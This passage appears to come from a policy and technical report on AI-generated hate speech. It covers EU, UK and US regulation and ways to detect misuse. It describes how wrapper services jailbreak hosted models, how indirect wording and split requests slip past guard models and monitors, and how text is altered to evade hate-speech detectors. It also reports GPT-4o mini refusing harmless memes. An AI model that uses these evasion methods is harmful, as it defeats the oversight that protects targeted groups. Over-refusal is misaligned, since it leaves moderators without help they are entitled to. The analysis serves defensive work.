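The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a detailed way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Providers can rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

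Signatories to the Code agree to plan for misuse. They agree to test a model with methods that match what realistic abusers could do, and to make its safeguards robust enough, given how they release the model, to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. They also have to consider how vulnerable the model is to having its guardrails removed and how many people are motivated to misuse it.

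It names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The Code doesn't name hate speech as a systemic risk, although a campaign that used tailored deception to change the beliefs of a large population might count as harmful manipulation, which it does name. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code gives hateful content as an example of a possible source.

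A provider could still conclude that hate speech isn't a systemic risk of its model. Under Article 3(65), the risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but even GPT-2 Small sometimes produced toxic text unprompted. On this reading, crude abuse doesn't meet the definition, whatever its volume. Recital 110 supports the opposite view by naming discriminatory content, but a recital can't override an article. The stronger argument for including hate speech is based on tasks that weak models do badly, such as running thousands of consistent personas in 20 languages and adapting each message to its target.

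### The 2026 ban on sexual images

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Much of the amendment delays or simplifies existing duties, but it also adds two prohibitions to Article 5. One bans systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and the other bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

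The bans divide responsibility more precisely than the rest of the Act does:

- A provider may not offer a system whose purpose is to make such material.
- A provider may not offer any other system if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report.
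- A deployer may not use any system for the purpose of making such material, even if its provider has done everything right.

The accompanying recital gives examples of safeguards, including refusal training, filters and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must take into account foreseeable ways to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification, and must take reasonable corrective steps when someone reports a bypass. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example as open source.

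Under these rules, a supplementary system can affect how the original provider's product is classified. For example, a wrapper service that uses a well-known jailbreak to make nude images of real people with a hosted image generator is illegal because of its purpose. If the generator's provider learns of the jailbreak and does nothing, its own product may become illegal too. The tools in Microsoft's suit over celebrity images would raise the same questions if someone offered them in the EU today. Retraining a model to remove its refusals is more likely than adding a wrapper to count as a significant technical modification, which would give the original provider a better defence.

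The EU has no similar rule for hate speech, and writing one would be harder. The new ban on intimate images covers realistic depictions of listed body parts and sexual acts. A classifier can recognise many of these from the image, but not whether the person consented. Whether a text is illegal hate speech depends far more on its context and on the country.

The Lyon company's software could therefore fall into almost any tier, depending on what it sells the output for.

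| Purpose of the service | Likely tier | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of a religious minority | Transparency risk | From 2 August 2026; the marking duty from 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Abuse intended to influence an election | High risk | From 2 December 2027 |
| Deceptive posts likely to lead people to cause serious harm | Possibly prohibited | From 2 February 2025 |
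| Realistic sexual images of real people without consent | Prohibited | From 2 December 2026 |

The election row has the latest date because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses by 16 months. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay gives businesses time to apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which are unfinished.

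### Enforcement so far

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A wrapper service built on another company's model normally falls under two authorities. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, also supervises systems built by the model's own provider, such as ChatGPT. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. If another company builds the system, a national authority is normally responsible for it. In the Lyon case, French officials would investigate the wrapper while the AI Office dealt with the model. The most useful evidence, such as the requests that the wrapper sent to the model, might be in records that the French authority does not directly supervise.

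The Act covers providers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But collecting a fine from an anonymous seller who takes cryptocurrency would probably be hard.

Official guidance is also incomplete. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on high-risk classification in February 2026, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* still described them as a draft in July. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the AI Office is preparing further guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. It adds that a system can move between risk tiers when someone adapts it for a new use. No published decision appears to have applied any of these rules to a wrapper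 service yet.

### Regulating the application

Hacker and colleagues wanted the law to concentrate on what people do with a model. They compared general-purpose models to screws, which have to meet strict standards if they go into a spacecraft but not if they are sold in a hardware shop. They argued that full risk management should likewise apply only when someone uses a model for a high-risk purpose, and mainly to the businesses that adapt and use it. A developer can't realistically analyse every possible use in advance, and if the law required this, only the largest companies could afford to release models.

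This fits the evidence that harm depends heavily on context, and it assigns duties to the people who choose the harmful purpose. But a criminal who sells jailbroken access won't set up a risk management system, whereas the model's provider is easy to find and can cut off the account. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes allocating duties according to principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. For a jailbreaking wrapper, these principles conflict because the builder controls the service and takes the profit, but the provider can foresee the misuse and is often better placed to stop it.

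To keep some responsibility with developers, Hacker and colleagues proposed extending the core of the EU's platform law to generative AI models. Approved outsiders, called trusted flaggers, would look for prompts that produce harmful text and search the internet for tools that get round safeguards. Developers would have to prioritize their reports and change the system so that the same method stopped working. This could work well against wrapper services built on hosted models, but it would do little about altered open-weight models.

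### Classifying scenarios

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, object that the Act's tiers are too static, since a system's broad field of use is a poor predictor of how dangerous it is in a particular situation. They adapt a method from climate risk research that divides risk into four factors, namely hazard (the source of possible harm), exposure (the people and values it could affect), vulnerability (whatever makes them easier to harm) and response (the measures that already reduce the risk).

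Their worked example is software that predicts reoffending, but the method also suits a chatbot with and without a wrapper.

| Factor | Chatbot alone | Chatbot with a hate-speech wrapper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Occasional hateful answers, through errors or hand-typed jailbreaks | Automatic jailbreaking, repetition and posting | Large |
| Exposure | Mostly the person who asked | The people under attack, and their dignity and equal treatment | Large |
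| Vulnerability | Minorities who already face hostility | The same minorities, with nobody obvious to complain to | Small |
| Response | Refusals, classifiers and account monitoring | Refusals defeated and monitoring weakened; platform moderation and criminal law remain | Large |

The model is the same in both columns. The factors can also make one another worse, and Novelli and colleagues consider the Act's failure to account for this a major omission. For example, removing the model's refusals and automatically posting everything it writes each make the other more dangerous.

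The next step is to estimate the event's likelihood and severity and look up the risk tier in a grid. Suppose the event is a campaign of 10,000 hateful posts within a year, and its severity is "serious", the second-highest of five levels. If the likelihood is 10% with the chatbot alone, the grid gives minimal risk. If the wrapper raises it to 90%, the grid gives unacceptable risk. A likelihood of 30% would give high risk. These likelihoods are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate the real ones well.

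The classification also depends on how the assessor defines the event. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will almost certainly give someone a hateful answer within a year. If one such answer counts as the event, and its severity is "light", the likelihood is close to 100% and an ordinary chatbot counts as high-risk on the grid. This is again the result that Hacker and colleagues ridiculed with their birthday invitation example.

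Novelli and colleagues then check whether the tier is proportionate, using a formula from legal theory:

W = (I × W₁) / (C × W₂)

*I* is how severely the tier's restrictions interfere with the value the system serves, such as free expression. It is 16 for a ban, 4 for high risk, 2 for limited risk (the transparency tier) and 1 for minimal risk. *C* is the importance of protecting the competing value, such as equal treatment, in this scenario, and runs from 1 to 16. *W₁* and *W₂* are the general weights of the two values. The tier is proportionate if the result is between 1 and 4, too strict if it is higher, and too lenient if it is lower.

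If free expression and equal treatment have the same general weight, W₁ and W₂ cancel out. For the wrapper, with *C* at 16, a ban gives 1 and is just proportionate, while the high-risk tier gives 0.25 and is too lenient. For the chatbot alone, with *C* at 1, a ban gives 16 and is much too strict. The other three tiers give 4, 2 and 1, all acceptable, so the formula doesn't determine which one should apply. Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can fix such numbers in advance and offer them mainly for clarity.

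The method captures a wrapper's effects better than the Act's list of purposes does, but it is less helpful for deciding who should be responsible. If regulators applied the wrapper's score to the chatbot's provider, any outsider could push a product into a banned tier by building an abusive service on it. The Omnibus avoids this problem for sexual images because its rule depends on whether the provider's own safeguards were adequate. Scenario-based tiers would also be less predictable for businesses. Novelli and colleagues consider replacing the Act's tiers this way the least practicable use of their method, and see more promise in using it for companies' own risk management.

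### The gap in the Digital Services Act

The EU's main law on harmful online content is the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which covers intermediaries such as social networks. A service that hosts content must let people report illegal material and must act on the reports. Online platforms must also give priority to reports from trusted flaggers and suspend repeat offenders. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce wider risks and undergo independent audits.

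Hacker and colleagues argued that the DSA had a dangerous gap, citing early experiments in producing hate campaigns, of the kind WithSecure ran. Its hosting rules apply to information that a user provides, but a chatbot writes the text itself. They supported this with L'Oréal v eBay, in which the EU's highest court ruled that a platform can lose its status as a neutral host merely by helping to promote users' offers, and a system that writes the content is even less neutral. They also saw a gap in private messaging, because closed groups on WhatsApp and Telegram fall outside most of the rules for platforms.

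The gap for generators has partly closed. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine, or that qualify as one themselves. Assessment of such a system starts with the platform's risk assessment and audit under the DSA. Grok on X is one example, and in January 2026 the Commission opened a formal DSA investigation into X over the chatbot. But a generator that runs as a separate service still has no general duty under the DSA to accept reports of harmful output unless it qualifies as a host or search engine. A small wrapper service falls far below the threshold of 45 million users, and closed groups remain outside the platform rules.

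The law applies more clearly at either end of the supply chain. A platform that receives the Lyon company's posts must handle reports about them, whether a person or a machine wrote the posts. Sites where people publish their own chatbots or altered models also store material at users' request, so they are probably hosts. Hosts must act on illegal content, but an uncensored model may not be illegal in itself.

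### The United States and the United Kingdom

The US has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's classes. In draft guidance on managing misuse risk, revised in January 2025, NIST asks developers to anticipate how people might abuse a model, and to measure and manage the risk before release. The guidance is voluntary and focuses on serious threats to public safety, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. NIST's 2024 profile of generative AI lists dangerous, violent or hateful content among 12 risks, with suggested actions but no penalties. A binding rule against hate speech generators would face constitutional problems, because the First Amendment protects most hateful speech that isn't a true threat or incitement to imminent lawless action.

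The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 is closer to the DSA. It regulates search engines and services on which users can share content with one another, and it treats posts that a user makes with an automated tool as the user's own. These services must assess and reduce the risk of listed crimes, including stirring up racial or religious hatred, or face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, said that the Act covers AI-generated posts in the same way as any others, and that a chatbot that searches several websites may count as a search engine. A wrapper service that only returned text to its customer, with no search or sharing, would fall outside both categories. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

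## Detecting misuse and acting on it

The first chance to detect a machine-written hate campaign is when someone asks a model for the text, and the last is when a reader reports the post. The model's provider can see the request and the account that made it, but seldom learns where the text was posted. The platform can see the post and the account that published it, usually without knowing whether a model wrote the text or which one.

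### Screening single requests

A provider can run a guard model, a classifier that labels each request safe or unsafe. Testers usually score guard models by the share of harmful requests they flag. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, objects that this gives a guard credit for flagging requests that the model would have refused even without the guard.

Karne prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, keeping the aim the same but making the wording indirect, direct or blunt. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, was run eight times on every version. It answered 12 of the blunt requests at least once, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne then set four guard models so that each wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary requests, and ran them on the indirect versions.

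| Guard model | Caught, of requests Gemma refused | Caught, of requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |

The model and the guards tend to fail on the same requests because both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. An indirect request is not necessarily a milder one. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them when the wording was softer, and for 86% of these, two graders rated at least one of the answers harmful.

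When all seven monitors that Karne tested were combined and held to a total false-alarm rate of 1%, they missed 184 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best guard alone. Training one guard on all three wordings of harmful and harmless requests worked better. It raised the share of answered requests the guard caught from 24% to 89%, but also caused some extra false alarms.

These requests covered many kinds of harm. For hate speech, the indirect version might be a request for a "worried neighbour" post about a new mosque, which contains little that either the model or its guard would flag.

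### Linking requests over time

A user's earlier requests can provide evidence of misuse that a single request lacks. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for repeated near-copies of requests that the model has refused, and for sudden changes of purpose within a session. The first sign can be misleading, because honest users also reword requests that the model has needlessly refused.

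Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a monitor that judges a user's history. They used biology and hacking questions that an attacker had split into harmless-looking parts. They measured the monitor's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

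On single parts, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60, or 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack. In the history-based version, the trained guard rated up to 400 of a user's requests. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, then used the 30 most suspicious requests together to classify the user as harmful or not. This raised the larger model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86.

If the scores of harmful and harmless users follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUC of 0.86 would catch only about 21% of harmful users when set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. Attackers could also mix in many harmless requests, which Brown and colleagues found increased false alarms in every classifier they tried.

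The method requires users to keep the same account and the provider to store a history of their requests. Brown and colleagues consider it fairly light on resources because it keeps only a few requests per user, but those are the ones most likely to be sensitive. If the councillor who received 400 abusive messages pasted them into a chatbot for help with a police statement, the provider's list of suspicious requests would consist of the threats against her. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much privacy users lose this way.

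*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* also tests whether monitors raise the alarm in time. It has about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on harmful tasks split into parts, which on the same bell-curve assumption means catching about half of the harmful cases at a 1% false alarm rate. But none of the 17 monitor set-ups was good at raising its first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and passes on the stolen data at message 68, so an alarm at message 71 comes too late.

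Late detection matters less for mass-produced abuse, because each post adds to the harm. Detecting a campaign after 100 of its 10,000 posts can still prevent the remaining 99%.

### Signs of a wrapper service

A wrapper service sends many people's requests, so it leaves different traces than a single abusive user does. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn the free access meant for a chatbot's own website or app into a separate service for other software. Of these projects, 93% date from 2026. One used a restaurant chain's customer-support chatbot to power programming tools.

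Hou and colleagues traced 1,588 routes by which the projects reached 64 AI services. Half of the routes rebuilt the prompt or the earlier conversation before sending it, so a provider may receive a whole dialogue as a single message. On 19% of the routes, the software could choose between several accounts or rotate through them, which spreads the traffic across their separate free allowances. Of the 62 services whose terms were available, 58 explicitly banned at least one of the practices involved. Providers therefore mostly have the rules they need, and the difficulty is detecting breaches. The study excluded projects whose only offence was producing forbidden content, so its count doesn't show how many wrappers serve people who want such content.

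The largest published case concerns the copying of a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which could pass for a busy user's activity. Anthropic says it linked the accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing and near-identical prompts. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but its description of the resellers fits what Hou and colleagues found in open code.

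A wrapper that depends on a jailbreak can also be easier to detect. Kriminal placed the same instructions before every customer's request, so a provider that found them in one account could search for them in all the others.

None of these signs proves abuse. Traffic through a university's shared login page also has one payment method, many users and a standard instruction at the start of each request. When the signs appear, it is better to ask the customer what the traffic is for than to cut it off automatically.

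Some wrappers run on the provider's own platform, where they should be easier to find. OpenAI lets users publish custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, in a public store. *HateBench* reports that several of these were designed to produce hate speech, including one whose suggested uses were writing posts for Facebook and Reddit. These GPTs are closer to a dedicated hate speech service than anything in the criminal markets. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes GPTracker, a project that collected more than 750,000 GPTs over eight months and found thousands that broke OpenAI's rules.

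### Detecting machine-written hate on platforms

Once the text is on a social network, the platform's hate speech detector has to recognise it. Developers trained most such detectors on human writing, and *HateBench* tests whether they also work on text from models. It uses 11,016 responses from six models, collected with the procedure that Becker and colleagues later repeated.

Two researchers labelled each response, and a third joined when they disagreed. Their agreement was good (0.846 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They discarded 3,178 refusals, leaving 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 others, and ran eight detectors on them. The table gives F₁ scores for four of these. For a single category, the score is

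F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of flags that are right and recall is the share of hateful texts that the detector flags. *HateBench* averages the scores for hateful and harmless text.

| Detector | All models | GPT-3.5 text | GPT-4 text | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| Moderation (OpenAI) | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
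| LFTW (Meta) | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective (Google) | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |

The detectors did better overall on machine-written text than on human comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. *HateBench* concludes that the detectors become less effective on text from newer models and need constant updating. The results don't fully support this conclusion, which is based mainly on comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. The score of one detector, TweetHate, hardly changed between the two.

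Much of the drop also came from harmless texts being wrongly flagged as hateful. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, often to praise a group emphatically, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Perspective classified 82% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts correctly but only 46% of GPT-4's. A platform that responded by making its detector stricter would wrongly flag even more harmless texts.

In their 2026 rerun, Becker and colleagues again found that detectors scored lower on GPT-4's text. They report the same for GPT-5, but GPT-5-nano wrote no hate speech in their test, so that result can only reflect text wrongly flagged as hateful. Testing how well detectors recognise a model's hate speech requires samples of it, which the best-defended models rarely produce. Hateful text from an altered 2026 open-weight model would be a more useful test.

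### Deliberate evasion

*HateBench* also tested attempts to get past the detectors. The researchers took 120 hateful texts that Moderation, Perspective and TweetHate had all flagged, and used software to change letters, words or whole sentences until the detector stopped flagging them.

The best word-level method got 97% or more of the texts past each detector. Some of the altered texts were no longer hateful, because the software had replaced the word for the group under attack. When the researchers protected those words, the method still got 85% to 96% of the texts through, and they judged at least 95% of a small sample to be as hateful as the originals. Paraphrasing whole sentences got 82% to 94% of the texts through, but fewer than half of those the researchers checked were still as hateful as the originals.

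Becker and colleagues found that these figures were somewhat too high. Six of the 120 texts would have passed OpenAI's detector unchanged, and success rates were about 6 percentage points lower on a fresh sample. OpenAI's newer detector was slightly harder to evade, but the least effective method still got 67% of the fresh sample past it.

The word-level method needed 207 to 329 queries per text on average, which makes it easy to notice. The researchers reduced the number of queries by training their own copy of each detector on that detector's outputs and testing changes against the copy. Only 21% to 50% of the resulting texts got past the real detector, but each text needed one query to it. *HateBench* therefore advises detectors' owners to watch for large numbers of very similar queries, especially while someone may be training a copy.

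In the tests, the attacker receives a detector score for every attempt. Anyone can get such a score from a public tool, but a social network that uses a private detector reveals only whether a post stays up. Each failed attempt there loses the attacker a post, and perhaps an account.

Google will close one of these public tools, Perspective API, after 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to a replacement, according to the tool's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Newspapers that use it to screen comments will have to choose another detector and set a new threshold, which can change who gets flagged.

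### Hateful memes

To judge a meme, a detector has to consider the picture and the caption together. A platform could use a multimodal model for this, but the model's safeguards may stop it from answering. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, asked GPT-4o mini whether memes from a research collection were hateful. It refused to assess 144 of the 487 memes, or 30%.

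Selvanayagam and Kurti then sent the 144 pictures again without the captions, and the model refused 72. They conclude that separate filters for pictures and text each caused half of the refusals, before the model could process the two together.

The evidence for the text filter is weaker than the paper suggests. The tests didn't include captions alone, so a meme that the model refused only because of the combination of picture and caption would count as a text refusal. The instruction also changed from judging hatefulness to analysing the picture, which could itself have made the model more willing to answer.

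GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, refused a familiar and harmless picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing, as well as photographs of Hitler, which a moderator would need to assess. A platform that used this model would have to send 30% of such memes to human reviewers or leave them unchecked. Newer models may refuse less often, and providers could give approved moderation teams a version that refuses less.

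### Watermarks and detectors of AI text

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds as the model writes. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the provider makes the model slightly favour one. In ordinary text, about half of the tokens come from the favoured half by chance.

If 130 of 200 tokens come from the favoured half, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is below 1 in 50,000. In a 20-token post, the same proportion is 13 tokens, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 13% of the time. Many abusive posts are only a sentence long, so a platform would have to combine many posts from an account to get strong evidence.

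Rewording watermarked text weakens the pattern, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can usually leave the watermark out. *SoK* (2025), a survey on whether watermarks are ready for use, notes that people may imitate a hosted model and sell cheaper access to the imitation. The imitation may lack the original's watermark.

AI-text detectors work without the provider's cooperation because they look for typical features of machine writing. A short post gives them less text to analyze, which helps explain some of the false alarms in Yang and Menczer's test on Twitter.

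Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would show only that a model wrote a post, not that the post was harmful. It would flag a refugee who uses a chatbot to write in her new language and miss a man who types his own threats. Platforms' rules against hate speech apply however a post was written, so platforms gain little from knowing that a particular post came from a model. That information is more useful as a clue that several accounts belong to one operator.

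### Finding coordinated accounts

Investigators can often detect networks of fake accounts by their behaviour. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 70 fake local news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts, most of which dated from June and July 2025. Anthropic detected the network that September, when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The operators had adjusted the tone for different regions, but that didn't hide the similarity.

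A model could have reworded the articles more thoroughly, but that would not have changed the three-minute gaps, the shared links or the fact that the accounts all appeared in the same two months. Coordination is therefore a better clue than wording when text is very easy to vary.

More careful operators also disguise their behaviour. Anthropic removed an account that had used Claude to build a commercial platform with about a thousand fake X accounts, which targeted voters in Malaysia and exploited divisions over race and religion. The software made each account behave normally for a while before using it, and regularly changed the account's internet address. Anthropic had the operators' requests to Claude as evidence, while X would have had only the accounts.

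Innocent people also coordinate their posts. After an attack on a mosque, hundreds of worshippers might post the same appeal within minutes, some from accounts they had just opened. Researchers seldom know for certain who runs an account, so they can't easily measure how often platforms mistake such groups for fake networks.

### Why most flags can be wrong

As with filters on requests, most of a platform's flags can be wrong when abuse is rare. In an invented example, a platform receives 10 million posts, of which 10,000 are AI-written hate. Its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 9,000 posts correctly and 99,900 wrongly, so about 92% of its flags are wrong.

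| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written hate | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Everything else | 9,990,000 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 108,900 |

Only 9,000 of the 108,900 flags are correct, or about 8%. If the platform removed every flagged post automatically, it would delete 11 other posts for each AI-written hateful one. Some of those would be hateful posts written by people, which the platform might also want to remove, but most would probably be harmless. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one post in 1,100.

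Human review would correct many of these mistakes, but checking all 108,900 flagged posts at 30 seconds each would take about 900 hours. Reviewers would also miss the 1,000 hateful posts that the detector didn't flag. A platform could automatically remove only the posts with the highest scores, where wrong flags should be rarer, and send the other flagged posts to reviewers.

The assumed false-positive rate of 1% is also optimistic for posts about minorities. *HateBench*'s figures imply that TweetHate wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless texts and OpenAI's detector about 19%. Those texts were harder to classify than ordinary posts because they were all about particular groups and many contained swearing. But people who write about their own religion or sexuality produce this kind of text.

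In a test by Becker and colleagues, Perspective correctly flagged 87 posts about gay people as hateful and wrongly flagged 508 others, including one whose writer said they were glad to be gay. The total is larger than the number of machine-written texts about any one group in the test, so these posts probably came from the human comments used for comparison. Becker and colleagues attribute the errors to their choice of threshold, since the problem didn't appear with the original results. They had chosen the threshold that gave the best overall F₁ score, so a platform that optimised its detector in the same way could silence gay users without noticing.

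Suppose 200,000 of the harmless posts in the example mention being gay, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of them. These posts then account for 20,000 of the 99,900 wrong flags, or 20%, although they make up only 2% of the harmless posts.

Judging accounts instead of individual posts would prevent most of these errors. If an abusive account makes 50 hateful posts, the detector flags about 45 of them. If the platform acted only on accounts with at least ten flags in 50 posts, an ordinary user whose posts are wrongly flagged 1% of the time would almost never reach that number. A user whose posts are wrongly flagged 10% of the time would reach it about 2.5% of the time, so the rule would still be worse for minorities. It would also miss an operator who makes one post from each of 10,000 accounts, so the platform would still need to search for coordinated accounts.

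### Identity checks and stolen access

If detection is unreliable, a provider can try to make accounts harder to obtain or replace. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that some new users would have to show a government-issued ID and take a live selfie, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. Okta sells login systems, so it has a commercial interest in this subject.

Weaker checks have failed. Anthropic found that operators linked to Iranian state institutions had got through its registration checks using foreign phone numbers and had used VPNs, which hide a user's location. Their output included aggressive material about the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority, making this one of the few provider-reported cases that clearly involve a protected group. Anthropic identified the operators partly because they kept mentioning their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude.

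An ID check would have made those accounts harder to open, but there is no published evidence of how much abuse such checks prevent. They also reduce users' privacy. A dissident or a gay teenager may have good reasons not to show a chatbot company their passport, and may stop using the service.

Criminals can also take over accounts that have already passed the check. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined data that malware had stolen from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. The data contained login tokens for AI services, which browsers keep so that users don't have to sign in every time. Someone with a valid token may be able to enter the account without a password, an ID or a selfie.

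Access keys for businesses have the same weakness, as the Storm-2139 case showed. In one of Anthropic's cases, hackers used a company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. One of the hackers had also downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left there.

Much of this is preventable. A key that expired after a day would have been worth far less to a thief than one that worked for three weeks, and a spending limit would have restricted what the hackers could do with it. Providers could make short-lived keys and spending limits standard. These measures are easier to justify than most measures against abuse because they protect the customer's money as well as the public.

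### Bans and shared warnings

Providers most often respond to misuse by closing accounts. OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. That figure doesn't show what happened to the networks afterwards.

The evidence on what happens after a ban is discouraging. A single person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 longer stories about political opponents. Anthropic expected the operator to return after the ban and built detection for the operation's habits, such as its fixed batches of 15 headlines and three stories. In the distillation cases, Anthropic says a new account replaced each one it banned.

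A ban still hinders the abuser. Someone who needs ten thousand posts has to keep buying or creating accounts, and each new one is another chance to make a mistake. Bans achieve more when the provider has linked an operator's accounts, because banning all 29 together forces the operator to start again, while banning them one at a time barely interrupts the work.

Warnings from other companies can help link related activity. OpenAI notes that malicious activity is rarely limited to one platform. Anthropic sends other companies details of the sites and accounts it finds. It says that in some of the distillation cases, industry partners who had observed the same people and behaviour helped confirm who was responsible. That is evidence that sharing information improves investigations, though nobody seems to have measured whether it reduces abuse.

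Sharing reports of misuse also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists a moderation team as a source of hate speech and three others copy the entry, the team loses four services at once and may never learn why. Providers could limit the damage by sharing their evidence along with their conclusion, and by requiring each recipient to check the evidence.

### What still works against a downloaded model

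No provider monitors a downloaded model, so the remaining measures apply to the model's distribution, the person behind the campaign or the published posts.

| Measure | Best evidence of effect | Against a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by the provider | No measurement; operators passed phone checks | No effect |
| Protecting access keys | Indirect: one stolen key worked for about three weeks | No effect |
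| Bans by the provider | Abusers replaced accounts, at some cost | No effect |
| Shared warnings | Partners helped to identify those responsible | Useful once the posts appear |
| Removal from hosting sites | GPT-4chan had over 1,400 downloads before removal | Reduces new downloads only |
| Court action | Microsoft's seizure of one website | Possible if investigators can identify the operator |
| Detection and bans by the platform | Mixed, with many wrong flags | Works much as it does for other posts |

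Removing a model from a hosting site makes it harder for casual users to find, but existing copies stay in circulation, as GPT-4chan's did. Thousands of uncensored models are available, so removing one barely reduces the supply, and hosting sites would have to act on many at once. They would also have to decide whether a model that refuses nothing breaks their rules even if a security team has a good use for it.

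Courts can act against a person regardless of which model they used. But there is no sign of a final judgment even in the Storm-2139 case, where Microsoft had its own records. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no such records with a provider, so investigators would need the platform's login data or a seized computer.

The platform is therefore the only company that still has useful evidence. If the councillor's 400 messages came from a downloaded model, the platform could check whether the accounts were new, whether they wrote to her within the same few hours and whether they had written to anyone else. It could also let her hide messages from accounts less than a month old until someone she trusted had read them. An operator who prepared accounts in advance, as the builders of the Malaysian platform did, would get past that filter but would have to wait a month to replace each batch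 the platform banned.
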